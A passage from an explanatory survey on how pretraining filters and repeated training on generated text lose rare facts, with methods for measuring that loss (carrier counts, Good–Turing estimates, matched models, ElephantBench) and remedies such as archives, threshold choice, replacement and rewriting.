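| Filter, without replacing discarded text | 43% | 3.5 |
| Filter, with enough extra text to restore the original size | 43% | 1.5 |

Filtering without replacement makes the long-run result worse because generated text carries information from real documents in earlier rounds. For large samples, the formula implies that any classifier that raises the share of real text has this effect. Such a filter can still help for one round if the last model's error was high enough, which in this example means more than about 4.4 times the error of the model trained once on real text.

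Filtering also becomes harder as models improve. Let *D* be the total variation distance between real and generated text, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The share of real documents a classifier rejects and the share of generated documents it accepts must add up to at least 1 − *D*. When *D* is 0.2, a classifier that rejects 10% of real documents must accept at least 70% of generated ones. If 20% of the documents were real before filtering, at most about 24% would be real afterward.

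The analysis assumes that the chance of rejection depends only on whether a document is real or generated, not on its content. Under that assumption, the expected share of each kind of text stays correct. If the classifier mistook a rare dialect for machine writing more often than other real text, the dialect's expected share would fall too low, but the overall error rate would barely change. For example, if the dialect made up 1% of real text and the classifier wrongly rejected 10% of it but 5% of other real text, it would wrongly reject 5.05% of real text overall.

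Bakshi and Chakraborty's result is about detecting generated text, and this part of it is theoretical. The formula for the real share would also apply to a harm filter if *a* were the harmless share of the corpus. But the error formula would need a new derivation, because the developer would no longer want the model to reproduce the whole human distribution.

### Lost ancestry in a varied collection

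A collection can keep its overall variety even when nothing in it descends from many of its original sources. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built training tasks for AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They began with 639 existing tasks and had a model make them harder over 15 rounds. In each round, the model extended a task's solution, then rewrote its tests and instructions to match. A task could become a starting point for the next round if its solution passed the tests on a fresh system and its instructions covered what the tests required.

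The process produced 37,484 tasks. Of the 639 starting tasks, 363 had descendants in round 1. The share of those 363 that still had descendants fell from 98.3% in round 2 to 60.1% in round 15, the last round. The 218 starting tasks that still had descendants at the end were only 34% of the original 639.

The mix of subjects barely changed. Li and colleagues measured how evenly the tasks were spread across 19 domains, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The score was 0.821 for the seeds and 0.817 in round 15. No single seed accounted for more than 0.77% of the tasks in any round, partly because the developers limited how many tasks could come from the same parent.

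Both results are possible because one seed's descendants can replace another's in the same domain. Suppose there are 100 seeds, ten in each of ten domains, and that after several rounds all the tasks in each domain descend from a single seed. The domains are still equally common, so the diversity score is unchanged, but 90 seeds have no descendants. If one of those 90 seeds contained an unusual file format or a rare kind of network fault, that detail may be lost too.

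Small domains can also disappear without much effect on the score. Machine learning made up 0.3% of the seeds, or about two tasks, and was gone by round 5. Virtualisation, with about one task, was gone by round 15. Tasks in the collection also became more alike. The median similarity between a task and its closest neighbour rose from 0.22 in round 1 to 0.46 in round 15, on a scale where 1 means identical.

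The loss of seeds does not prove that the selection was biased. The 363 seeds had an average of nearly eight descendants in round 1. If each later task had come from a randomly chosen task in the previous round, a seed with that many descendants would have had about a 37% chance of losing them all by round 15. The observed loss was 40%. This comparison is rough because the limits on each parent's descendants should have reduced chance losses, while differences in how many descendants each seed started with would have increased them.

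Li and colleagues tested whether tasks worked, not whether they were harmful, and counted lineages instead of facts. Losing a lineage also doesn't necessarily remove knowledge, because the model that generates the tasks may have learned the same material elsewhere, and the original seeds are still available.

### Selection that rewards more than typical text

Selection can also preserve content that would otherwise disappear. Theorem 2 in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* concerns programs that choose each word based on a short stretch of preceding text but can look several words ahead before publishing. Riis examines what happens to longer patterns when such programs keep learning from what they publish.

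If programs publish whatever they generate, the corpus settles into a state that Riis calls shallow. Its longer patterns are exactly those that a program without lookahead would produce, so looking ahead no longer helps. If the programs instead select what they publish for quality, correctness or novelty, the corpus can settle into a state that keeps longer patterns. For example, rewarding matched brackets would help preserve a pattern that a program with a very short memory could not maintain.

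The difference between the corpus and the output of a short-memory program, measured in bits, falls to zero in the first case but stays above zero in the second. It is at most *L* log₂ *s*, where *L* is the number of words the program looks ahead and *s* is here the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of five and a lookahead of two, the limit is about 4.64 bits.

The theorem on quality-based publication assumes that the standard requires patterns a short-memory program cannot produce, and that texts that fall just short of it still have some chance of publication. It does not cover abrupt cut-offs, which most harm filters use. It also concerns the structure of text, not the survival of particular facts, so a corpus could keep its long arguments and balanced brackets while losing the only account of a village's flood history.

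Riis's experiment with Conan Doyle's fiction shows that selection can have a drawback even when it works as intended. Over ten rounds, a filter that favoured words with viable continuations let the model keep using its full memory for longer, but made the text more repetitive. Riis also distinguishes between learning from finished work and learning from the process behind it. If a filter allows only successful proofs or working programs to be published, later models get good examples to copy, but not the failed attempts that could teach them how to search for a solution.

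### Several rewards instead of one

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied selection by reward functions, which give each output a score. Earlier work had shown that repeatedly selecting by one fixed reward concentrates a model's output on whatever scores highest. Falahati and colleagues instead choose between two rewards at random each time, using the first with probability *q* and the second otherwise. If each selection draws on many candidates, the share of an output *x* is multiplied each round by

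*q* exp(*r*₁(*x*))/*Z*₁ + (1 − *q*) exp(*r*₂(*x*))/*Z*₂,

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards, and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the current averages of exp(*r*₁) and exp(*r*₂) over the model's output.

The averages keep both favoured kinds of text from disappearing. Suppose the first reward makes practical text ten times as likely to be selected as literary text, the second does the reverse, and each is used half the time. When practical text is only 10% of the output, *Z*₁ is low, so the first reward gives practical text a large boost. The practical share rises to 27% after one round and 41% after two, and approaches one half. With the second reward alone, it would fall from 10% to about 1% in one round. Geneticists call this protection negative frequency-dependent selection, because a variant does better when it is rare.

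The proof assumes that each reward favours a separate region of possible outputs, that both regions are present at the start, and that retraining reproduces the selected distribution exactly. The final balance becomes less certain the more one reward also supports the other's region. In the example above, the theorem limits the final share of practical text to between 44% and 56%.

Adding rewards protects a rare fact only if at least one of them favours text that contains it. The proof assumes that the multiplier for content that neither reward favours always stays below a fixed value less than one, so that content's share shrinks at least geometrically. In the example, a third kind of text that scored as low as possible on both rewards would lose about four fifths of its share each round once the other two kinds were balanced.

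Falahati and colleagues found the same limit in a CIFAR-10 experiment, where they retrained an image generator for 25 rounds using rewards that each favoured one of the ten classes. With one reward, the final images were about as varied as a single class. Two equally used rewards raised the variety to the equivalent of three equally common classes, and five rewards raised it to 5.4, still far short of ten.

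Using the rewards unequally produced less variety than the theory predicts. For clearly separated classes and a *q* of 0.3, the theory predicts a split of about 30 to 70, which has an entropy (a measure of variety) of 0.61. The measured entropy was 0.036, so nearly all the images belonged to one class. A reward that represents a minority may need a larger role than its intended share of the output.

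In the experiment closest to a harm filter, Falahati and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds. In each round the model wrote 500 responses, and they trained it further on the ones they selected. They used two rewards to select responses, one for helpfulness and one from Llama Guard, a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. Selecting only for helpfulness or only for safety made the model worse on the other measure. Using each reward half the time kept both scores competitive.

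Using both rewards also preserved more varied wording. About 60% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under either reward alone. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, still rose by about 6, compared with 8 to 9 under a single reward. The safety score made unsafe responses less likely to be selected, whereas a typical harm filter removes everything above a threshold. The experiment did not track individual facts, so the more varied wording is only weak evidence that more rare knowledge survived.

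## Measuring what has been lost

Developers usually report how much text a filter removed and how the trained model scored on general tests. Neither figure shows which facts disappeared. To find out, developers can read the removed text, count the copies of particular facts before and after filtering, or test whether a trained model can answer questions about them.

### Reading a sample of removed documents

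The simplest check is to have people read a random sample of the removed documents and mark those that contain useful, harmless text. Suppose reviewers find such text in 60 of 400 documents, or 15%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, puts the true share between 11.8% and 18.8% with 95% confidence. For a filter that removed 35 million documents, as the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* did, this would be between 4.1 and 6.6 million documents.

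The interval accounts for random variation in which documents were sampled, but not for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers never missed useful text but wrongly reported it in 5% of the documents that had none, the true share would be 10.5%, which is outside the interval. Such mistakes are likely, since the two students who judged sentences for Stranisci and colleagues agreed only moderately after correcting for chance.

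Reviewers also need to look for useful passages in documents that deserved removal, or they will miss linked loss.

Results can depend on whether reviewers count documents or words. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2 and proposes seven filters, which would remove 6.10% of the documents but 16.31% of the words because the affected documents are long. One group of machine-translated pages makes up 0.28% of the documents and 3.22% of the words. To estimate how much useful text a filter removed, reviewers should therefore sample documents in proportion to their length. The audit also lists the documents to be removed, which lets other people check them.

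Counting the documents and tokens each filter removes helps reviewers decide where to look. Gowtham and colleagues report that the FLUX pipeline's rule against very short pages removed 9.0 million documents, averaging 52 tokens each. Its rule against pages with too few alphabetic words removed only 2.4 million documents, but they averaged 956 tokens. The second group contains nearly five times as much text, so it probably deserves more review time.

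Small samples easily miss rare mistakes. If a fraction *p* of documents contains an item, the chance that *n* random documents all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a 95% chance of finding an item present in 1% of documents requires a sample of about 300. An item present in one document in a million requires about 3 million, far too many for people to read. By the same rule, a kind of mistake that never appears in a sample of 400 could still affect 0.75% of removed documents, or about 260,000 out of 35 million.

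Even when reviewers do find a useful fact, the removed document does not show whether other copies remain in the corpus.

### Counting copies before and after filtering

A developer can check for other copies by listing specific facts and searching both the unfiltered and the filtered corpus for documents that contain them. Gu, Jedidi and Lin's search method for *NanoKnow* would work. A full search also avoids the 3/*p* problem, because it doesn't depend on a sample.

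The results form a frequency spectrum, which shows how many facts have exactly one carrier, exactly two, and so on. Geneticists count variants the same way. *Estimating Haplotype Frequency and Coverage of Databases* applies this method to haplotypes, which are sets of variants inherited together, to estimate how much of a population's variety a DNA database contains.

The table shows an invented list of 1,000 facts before and after a filter removes 30% of their carriers. In one case the filter removes each carrier independently. In the other it keeps or removes all of a fact's carriers together, as it might if they were reprints of one article.

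| Carriers | Facts before filtering | After independent removal | After removal together |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 171 | 300 |
| 1 | 480 | 476 | 336 |
| 2 | 240 | 220 | 168 |
| 3 | 160 | 104 | 112 |
| 4 | 120 | 29 | 84 |

Independent removal eliminates 171 facts, yet the number with one carrier barely changes, because facts that used to have two, three or four carriers now have one and replace those that disappeared. Someone who counted single-carrier facts only in the filtered corpus might conclude that the filter had removed few of them. The developer therefore needs to keep the unfiltered corpus, or at least the original counts.

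The shape of the spectrum also suggests how the filter works. Every row shrinks by the same 30% when the filter removes carriers together, but when it removes them independently, the bottom rows shrink most and facts accumulate near the top.

Carrier counts cover only the facts on the list, so the choice of facts matters. A list taken from Wikipedia or a filtered corpus will leave out many of the facts most at risk. Drawing facts from random unfiltered documents is better, but a fact with four carriers is then four times as likely to be chosen as a fact with one. In the example with independent removal, an estimate based on such a list would put the loss at 10.6% of facts, when the true figure is 17.1%. Weighting each fact by one divided by its original number of carriers corrects this.

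### Mapping retention by subject

Carrier counts can also show which subjects lose the most. Geneticists similarly map the retention ratio *B*, the share of harmless variation that remains under selection, at each point along a chromosome. They can't measure *B* directly, so they estimate it with a model.

Elyashiv, Sattath and colleagues (2016), in *A Genomic Map of the Effects of Linked Selection in Drosophila*, did this for fruit flies. They first marked the parts of the genome where harmful mutations could occur, such as genes. For any assumed mutation rate and strength of selection, Nordborg and colleagues' formula gives the effect of each of these sites on a harmless site some distance away. Adding up the effects gives *B* at the harmless site. The chance that two flies differ there is then

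π = 2*u*/(2*u* + 1/(2*NB*) + *S*),

where *u* is the local mutation rate, *N* is the effective population size without linked selection, and *S* is the effect of selective sweeps. The formula comes from following two copies of the site back through time. A mutation occurs on one of them at a rate of 2*u* per generation, while drift and sweeps bring them to a shared ancestor at the rate given by the other two terms. The copies differ if the mutation comes first. A lower *B* makes the shared ancestor more recent, which leaves less time for a mutation.

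Elyashiv and colleagues adjusted the unknown quantities until the predictions matched the differences among 125 lines of flies as closely as possible. The resulting map explained 71% of the variation in diversity between stretches of a million DNA letters. To check that they had not just fitted noise, they predicted the diversity of each stretch using a model fitted to all the others, and the results were almost as good.

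For humans, the best map in *Broad-scale variation in human genetic diversity levels is predicted by purifying selection* explained 60% of the variation at the same scale, compared with 32% for an earlier map. The earlier map, from *Widespread Genomic Signatures of Natural Selection in Hominid Evolution*, put the average *B* between 0.74 and 0.81. That range is close to later estimates, even though it came from one of the early models that fitted the data only if harmful mutations were implausibly common. A map can therefore predict the amount of loss quite well even when it is wrong about what caused the loss.

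No published study appears to have made a similar map for text. It would be easier to make than a genomic map because a developer who keeps the unfiltered corpus can count *B* directly. For each topic, *B* would be the number of listed facts with at least one carrier after filtering, divided by the number that had one before. The developer could then arrange topics by distance from the flagged subject, using a model that represents texts with similar meanings as nearby points.

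If the filter affects neighbouring subjects, *B* should be lowest near the flagged subject and rise with distance. For a biology filter, *B* might be low for livestock diseases, higher for farming and close to one for medieval architecture. If the filter removes whole documents, distance within a document would not matter.

Such a map also needs a control, because some topics may lose text for unrelated reasons, such as poor formatting. Elyashiv and colleagues compared diversity around mutations that changed a protein with diversity around mutations that did not. Diversity dipped near both kinds, partly because both occur inside genes, but it dipped much more around the mutations that changed proteins. For text, the control could be a second map, made with a filter that removes documents at random but takes as many from each source as the real filter does.

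A text map would be unreliable for small topics. If 14 of a topic's 20 listed facts remain, *B* is 0.70, but the 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.85. With 2,000 listed facts and the same *B*, the interval would run from 0.68 to 0.72. Genomic maps are also less accurate over shorter stretches of DNA.

### Estimating facts that nobody listed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gives a simple solution that he credits largely to Alan Turing. If a random sample contains *N* animals, and *n*₁ species appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about

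*n*₁/*N*.

To see why, we can set aside one animal from the sample at random. Its species is missing from the rest of the sample only if it was the sample's sole member of that species, which has a probability of *n*₁/*N*. This fraction is the Good–Turing estimate of the share of the population that belongs to species not yet seen.

It does not give the number of unseen species. For that, one common method is the Chao1 estimator, which adds

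*n*₁²/(2*n*₂)

to the number of species observed, where *n*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, explain the reasoning. If every species is expected to appear λ times, the number seen once is about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice is about λ/2 times the number seen once. Eliminating λ gives the formula. Real species are not equally common, which makes the result a lower bound when the sample is large.

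The table shows the results of applying both methods to 1,000 statements of fact drawn at random from an invented corpus before filtering and 1,000 drawn after.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different facts in the sample | 600 | 500 |
| Facts seen once | 400 | 300 |
| Facts seen twice | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the next statement gives a new fact | 40% | 30% |
| Estimated number of unseen facts (Chao1) | 800 | 450 |
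| Estimated total | 1,400 | 950 |

The number of different facts in the sample falls by 17%, but the estimated total falls by 32%. The Good–Turing estimate also falls because the filtered corpus has fewer rare facts left to find, so the sample's higher coverage of the corpus is not an improvement. The estimated totals before and after filtering are both lower bounds, so the 32% is only a rough estimate of the loss.

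Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in Shakespeare's works, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. By the Chao1 estimate, Shakespeare knew at least another 23,800 words. Efron and Thisted used a different method and put the minimum at about 35,000. The two results are compatible because both are lower bounds, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

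Schmitz and Rahmann tested many such methods on simulated populations with 10,000 species. Methods based on the species seen once tended to underestimate the total when species differed greatly in frequency and the sample contained only 1% to 5% of the population. Facts in a corpus also differ greatly in frequency, and any practical sample would be much smaller than 1%.

Because developers know how large their corpus is, they can instead estimate how many new facts a larger sample would contain. If the additional sample is *t* times as large as the first, the expected number is

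*tn*₁ − *t*²*n*₂ + *t*³*n*₃ − …,

where *n*₃ is the number of facts seen three times. This works well when *t* is at most 1. For larger samples the terms grow quickly and the total swings wildly, so statisticians use smoothed versions that give the later terms less weight. The best methods that Schmitz and Rahmann tested gave accurate totals for samples up to ten times the size of the original.

Errors in the data can distort all these estimates. If software misreads a common fact, the misreading looks like a new fact with one copy. In the unfiltered example, 40 such errors would raise *n*₁ by 10% but the estimated number of unseen facts by 21%, from 800 to 968. Misread DNA causes the same problem in genetics, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes estimating the true number of items seen once from the numbers of items seen more than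 once.

The methods also assume that each item is drawn independently, but statements from the same document, or from reprints of it, are not. *Forking* (2026) tested the Good–Turing estimate on training text by predicting how often a familiar run of words would have a continuation that had not followed it before. The estimate correctly tracked the decline in new continuations as the run became more common, but it was too low overall.

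Finally, comparisons need samples of similar size, since a larger sample nearly always contains more facts. Ecologists use rarefaction, which randomly reduces the larger sample until it matches the smaller one. *On species richness and rarefaction* compares matching samples by size with matching them by coverage, the share of the population that belongs to species found in the sample. Which method is used can affect the result. In the example above, the two samples are the same size, but their estimated coverage is 60% before filtering and 70% after it.

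### Testing matched models

A fact can remain in a corpus without a model learning it, so measuring the loss of knowledge requires testing models. The clearest test compares two models that are identical in design and training except that one learns from filtered text. Without such a pair, a developer can't separate the filter's effect from other influences on the model. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers kept 2.96 million of 9.65 million candidate records. The paper does not credit any filter with improving the model because no matching model was trained without that filter.

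O'Brien and colleagues trained matched filtered and unfiltered models, but mostly tested them on general exams and questions about the hazard. A better test of lost knowledge would use questions written from the harmless parts of removed documents. Suppose the unfiltered model answers 30% of 2,000 such questions correctly and the filtered model answers 24%. If 200 questions are answered correctly only by the unfiltered model and 80 only by the filtered one, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 4.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

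Questions from documents that the filter kept provide a control. If the filtered model does one point better on those, perhaps because the remaining text makes up more of its training data, the loss specific to the removed documents is about seven points. A third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random, would show how much of this loss comes from the filter's choices.

The developer should also sort the questions by how many carriers remain, because a wrong answer means something different when the filter removed every carrier than when fifty are left. Two training runs can also differ by chance, and the interval above accounts only for the choice of questions, so the developer would ideally train several models of each kind.

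Even matched models can't reveal the loss of facts that the unfiltered model was too small to learn.

These questions test facts that somebody chose in advance. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) propose a more open-ended test called KnowSum. They asked models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems, then checked the answers against reference works and merged different names for the same theorem. They used a smoothed estimator to predict how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers.

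ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 versus 702) but was estimated to know fewer in total (1,064 versus 1,189). A developer could compare matched models in the same way, although the estimates partly reflect how varied a model's answers are. LLaMA-V3-3B, a small model, was estimated to know 3,002 human diseases and ChatGPT-4o 1,096, but the small model is unlikely to know more about medicine. Checking answers against reference works also excludes any fact too obscure to be in them.

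### ElephantBench

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) presents ElephantBench, a test with questions written from text that a quality filter would remove. To find this text, the researchers scored a web collection with the quality classifier from DCLM and kept only the documents below a threshold.

They then looked for pairs of documents that disagreed about a fact. For example, one page says 78 members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, and another says 80. A language model turned 4,127 such disagreements into 8,254 candidate questions. Each answer needed support from a document in the collection and from an independent, authoritative source elsewhere on the web. After human review and the removal of duplicates, 1,094 questions in 22 fields remained.

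Models had to answer from memory and were told to give every value they recalled. A response counted as complete if it included all the accepted answers, partial if it included only some, and failed if it included none or added a wrong one. The table shows the results for five of the 32 models.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
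| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The best models nearly always gave at least one of the answers to a question, but gave all of them only about half the time. Completeness varied by subject, from 38.7% for people, organisations and events to 6.2% for consumer products. For 206 questions, including the one about the marriage bill, no model gave every answer.

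Pan and colleagues also counted the documents in the web collection that supported each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common answer (measured on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in complete responses. Greater support for the more common answer was mainly associated with fewer failures.

The scores do not prove that filtering caused the missing answers. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so outsiders do not know whether these models' corpora included the low-scoring documents. Pan and colleagues therefore describe their findings about document counts as associations. They also had no matched models that differed only in filtering.

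Some knowledge may also be stored in a model but missing from its responses. GPT-5.6 Sol gave complete responses to 45% of the questions when it reasoned at length, but only 31% with its reasoning turned off or reduced. Filtering can't explain that difference, since the same model produced both results. And some of the missing answers may be errors in the original sources, in which case a filter that removed them would have done no harm.

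The test is also a poor guide to the most serious losses, because every answer had to have support outside the low-scoring documents. This requirement excludes facts found only in text that the filter would remove, so the high rate of partial answers doesn't show that such facts are safe. Running the same questions on matched models would show whether filtering affects recall of the less common answers, but measuring complete loss would require questions about those excluded facts.

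### Forecasting loss over several rounds

These measurements each describe one moment, but some losses build up over several rounds of filtering. Running the whole sequence of rounds for every setting would take a lot of compute. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a way to forecast the result of six rounds from models trained for only one round.

Each round of their experiments used 128 training examples, some real and the rest generated by the previous model. Sometimes they also made random changes to the generated examples. They tracked a rare group and the core of its most typical members to find out how likely the core was to fall below half of its real share by the sixth round.

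The researchers began with a few short sequences at selected settings. They used the output to build many training sets with different numbers of rare examples, then trained a separate model on each to measure, for instance, how often a model trained on six rare examples would generate rare examples. From these rates, they calculated the probability of every possible number of rare examples in the next training set, and repeated the calculation for six rounds. They finalized the forecasts before running the full sequences that tested them.

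The method uses exact counts because approximations work badly for rare items. In 2,178 simulated settings, the exact calculation had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 1.85 for an approximation based on a bell curve.

The average error in the forecast risk was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of model that generated points on a plane. The tenth, a standard DDIM (a type of image generator), had an error of 16.4 points. Its mistakes accumulated, and by the sixth round 47% of its rare examples were outliers, so measurements from a single round could not represent its later behaviour. Changing how it generated examples reduced the error to 4.9 points.

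Zhang and colleagues designed a check to identify such models in advance by testing whether the core's share kept changing between rounds. The check was imperfect, since only two of the four new kinds of model it classed as stable met every standard for a successful forecast, though the other two narrowly missed.

Another test of the method used pictures of shirts and bags, with bags as the rare group. The method's average error over four settings was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for assuming that each model copies the proportions in its training data. This experiment produced the case mentioned earlier, in which bags remained common but typical bags became scarce.

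In each round, the random changes turned some shirts into vague bag-like shapes, which raised the share of bags among the generated training pictures by 2.3 percentage points. They also distorted typical bags, which lowered the share of typical bags by 3.7 points. After six rounds, typical bags had 57% of their original share with the changes and 82% without them. A monitor that counted all bags, typical or not, would have shown the rare group growing.

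The same could happen with text. A model might keep writing about a rare disease while dropping the symptoms that distinguish it from common diseases. Carrier counts for those symptoms would show the loss, but a count of documents on the disease would not.

Nobody has yet tested the forecasting method on text, and a training set of 128 examples is tiny compared with a corpus. Forecasts also don't transfer from one process to another. Zhang and colleagues used measurements made without random changes to forecast the risk in a setting with random changes. They predicted 9%, but observed 35%. A developer would probably need new single-round measurements after every significant change to a filter.

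### Choosing a measure

The table matches each measure to the kinds of loss it can detect.

| Measure | Loss it can detect | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Review of removed documents | False positives, and linked loss if reviewers look for useful passages | Whether other copies remain |
| Carrier counts | Disappearance of listed facts through filtering or drift | Facts not on the list |
| Retention map | Bias against subjects close to the hazard | Individual facts and small topics |
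| Good–Turing and richness estimates | Overall loss of rare facts through filtering or drift | Which facts disappeared, and why |
| Matched models with questions from removed documents | Knowledge a model lacks because of the filter | Facts that neither model could learn |
| ElephantBench | Poor recall of less common answers | The cause, and facts found only in removed text |
| Forecasts from single rounds | Loss of rare groups through repeated copying, including random changes | Models whose errors build up over rounds |

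## Limiting the loss

A rare fact can disappear because one filter removes every document that contains it, because several filters each remove a few of those documents, or because a model leaves it out when generating the next corpus. No single remedy addresses all three causes. Keeping the original documents stops losses from building up between rounds. Careful thresholds, replacement text and rewriting reduce the loss from a single filter, and fresh text and topic quotas bring back facts that have become scarce.

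### Filtering from an archive

The simplest remedy is to keep every document in an archive and build each round's corpus by filtering that archive instead of the previous round's corpus. A filter's mistakes then affect only the rounds that use that filter. In the earlier example, five independent filters applied in sequence, each removing 30% of documents, had a 58% chance of eliminating a fact found in only three documents. If each filter starts from the archive, the fact has a 2.7% chance of being absent from any one round, and it can return in the next.

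An archive doesn't help while every filter makes the same mistake. If a filter removes each of a fact's three carriers with probability 0.9 and never changes, the fact has a 73% chance of being absent from every round. But an archive lets the developer recover pages after correcting the filter. Someone who noticed that a biology filter was removing sports news could fix the rule and get the basketball article back. Downloading the pages again is a poor substitute, because web pages change and disappear.

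Archived text also protects against drift if each new model trains on it alongside model-written text, as Le's experiments with accumulated corpora showed.

Storing text is cheap. The 500 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in the first stage of training would take up roughly two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Running the filter again costs more. Their full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, while training one model on the same kind of chip took about 15,600. Filtering needed less than 1% as much arithmetic as training but about 18% as much chip time. At $4 per chip-hour, each round of filtering would cost about $11,500. A developer who stores each document's scores can change a threshold without running the classifier again, and only has to score new documents or apply new filters. New filters are likely. *Beam Model Technical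 Report*, for example, describes plans to add detection tailored to individual harms.

Security is a harder problem, because the rejected documents are a collection of what the filter was meant to hide. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance on their two main tests for no more than about $80 of computing time, even in a model with 3 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good data, not computing power. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity materials that included their own attack data. A stolen archive could supply such data. O'Brien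 and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed.

A developer can encrypt the archive, limit who can read it and store the filter's scores separately, although a thief could still run a new classifier to find the dangerous documents. Permanent deletion may be safer for the most dangerous documents, which no future filter is likely to accept. The developer could first copy out any facts unrelated to the danger.

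The law also limits what an archive can hold. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, licences can expire, and some material is illegal to possess. If the law requires removing only a name, the developer can redact it and keep the rest of the page. A list of deleted items, stored as digital fingerprints instead of text, would stop a later crawl from adding them again.

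### Choosing a threshold

An archive leaves open how much a filter should remove in each round. Chen and colleagues studied this at Anthropic by training pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text, and varying the filter's threshold. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. For multiple-choice tests, they measured how much of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing the filtered model kept:

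(*A*₁ − 25)/(*A*₀ − 25),

where *A*₁ and *A*₀ are the percentages that the filtered and unfiltered models answered correctly. At their chosen threshold, the scores of 30.8% and 33.7% on hazardous questions give 0.67, so filtering removed a third of the advantage without a significant drop on any harmless test. Across the other thresholds, the mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

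In tests by Chen and colleagues, the classifier with the highest score did not make the best filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, scored 0.96 at sorting test documents, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. But when the researchers combined the two in a two-step filter, models trained on the filtered text had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that their test documents, written by a language model, were too different from real web pages. A developer should therefore compare filters by training small models on the filtered text, not only by classifier scores.

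The overall share of removed documents that are harmful can hide how many harmless ones a stricter threshold removes. Suppose a filter removes a million documents, of which 60% are harmful, and a stricter threshold removes 1.5 million, of which 44% are harmful. Only 60,000 of the extra 500,000 documents are harmful, so 88% of them are harmless. The developer should review a sample from this extra group and count how many of the listed facts would no longer appear in any remaining document. Natural science scores can show broad damage but not the loss of individual rare facts.

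### Replacing removed documents

After a filter removes documents, the developer can replace them with harmless text on related subjects. This keeps the model from losing general competence in a field where the filter removed much of the training text.

In the weaker version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced documents removed from the last stage of training with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These shared much of the removed documents' scientific vocabulary, so they were more likely than random web pages to cover related facts. The resulting model did almost as well as the unfiltered one on general exam questions, but the weaker filter also removed fewer documents, so it is unclear how much the replacements helped.

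Kyle O'Brien has since said that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology text made up for most of the loss of harmless knowledge, but he gave no figures. This is plausible for textbook biology, which appears in many documents. Replacement restores a rare fact only if one of the new documents states it.

### Rewriting documents

Rewriting a document instead of removing it can save the particular facts it contains. A language model writes a new version without the flagged passage. Removing individual tokens also keeps the rest of the document, but a rewriter can repair the sentences around the gap.

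Some rewriting keeps the sensitive subject but changes how the text presents it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes rewriting harmful examples to keep useful knowledge while explaining why the material is risky. This works better for insults and propaganda than for weapons instructions, because an attacker can ignore the warning and still use the instructions.

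In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained each model on a different selection. They then trained the models for safety, trained them further on ordinary mathematics problems, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for models trained on the raw data and 43.8% for models trained only on text scored 0. Adding rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 lowered the rate to 33.6%, so for this kind of harm, rewriting bad documents was safer than removing them.

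The rewrites can still lose facts. In one example from Maini and colleagues, the original text is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It says that lynching postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The paper prints only the opening, which leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade. A model could learn the moral lesson from it without learning what happened in Duluth.

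#### How many facts survive

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of facts directly. They generated 10,000 descriptions of invented companies and treated each company's current chief executive as public information and its incoming one as private. They then trained small models on three versions of the descriptions.

| Training text | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
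|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Names redacted by a commercial detector | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

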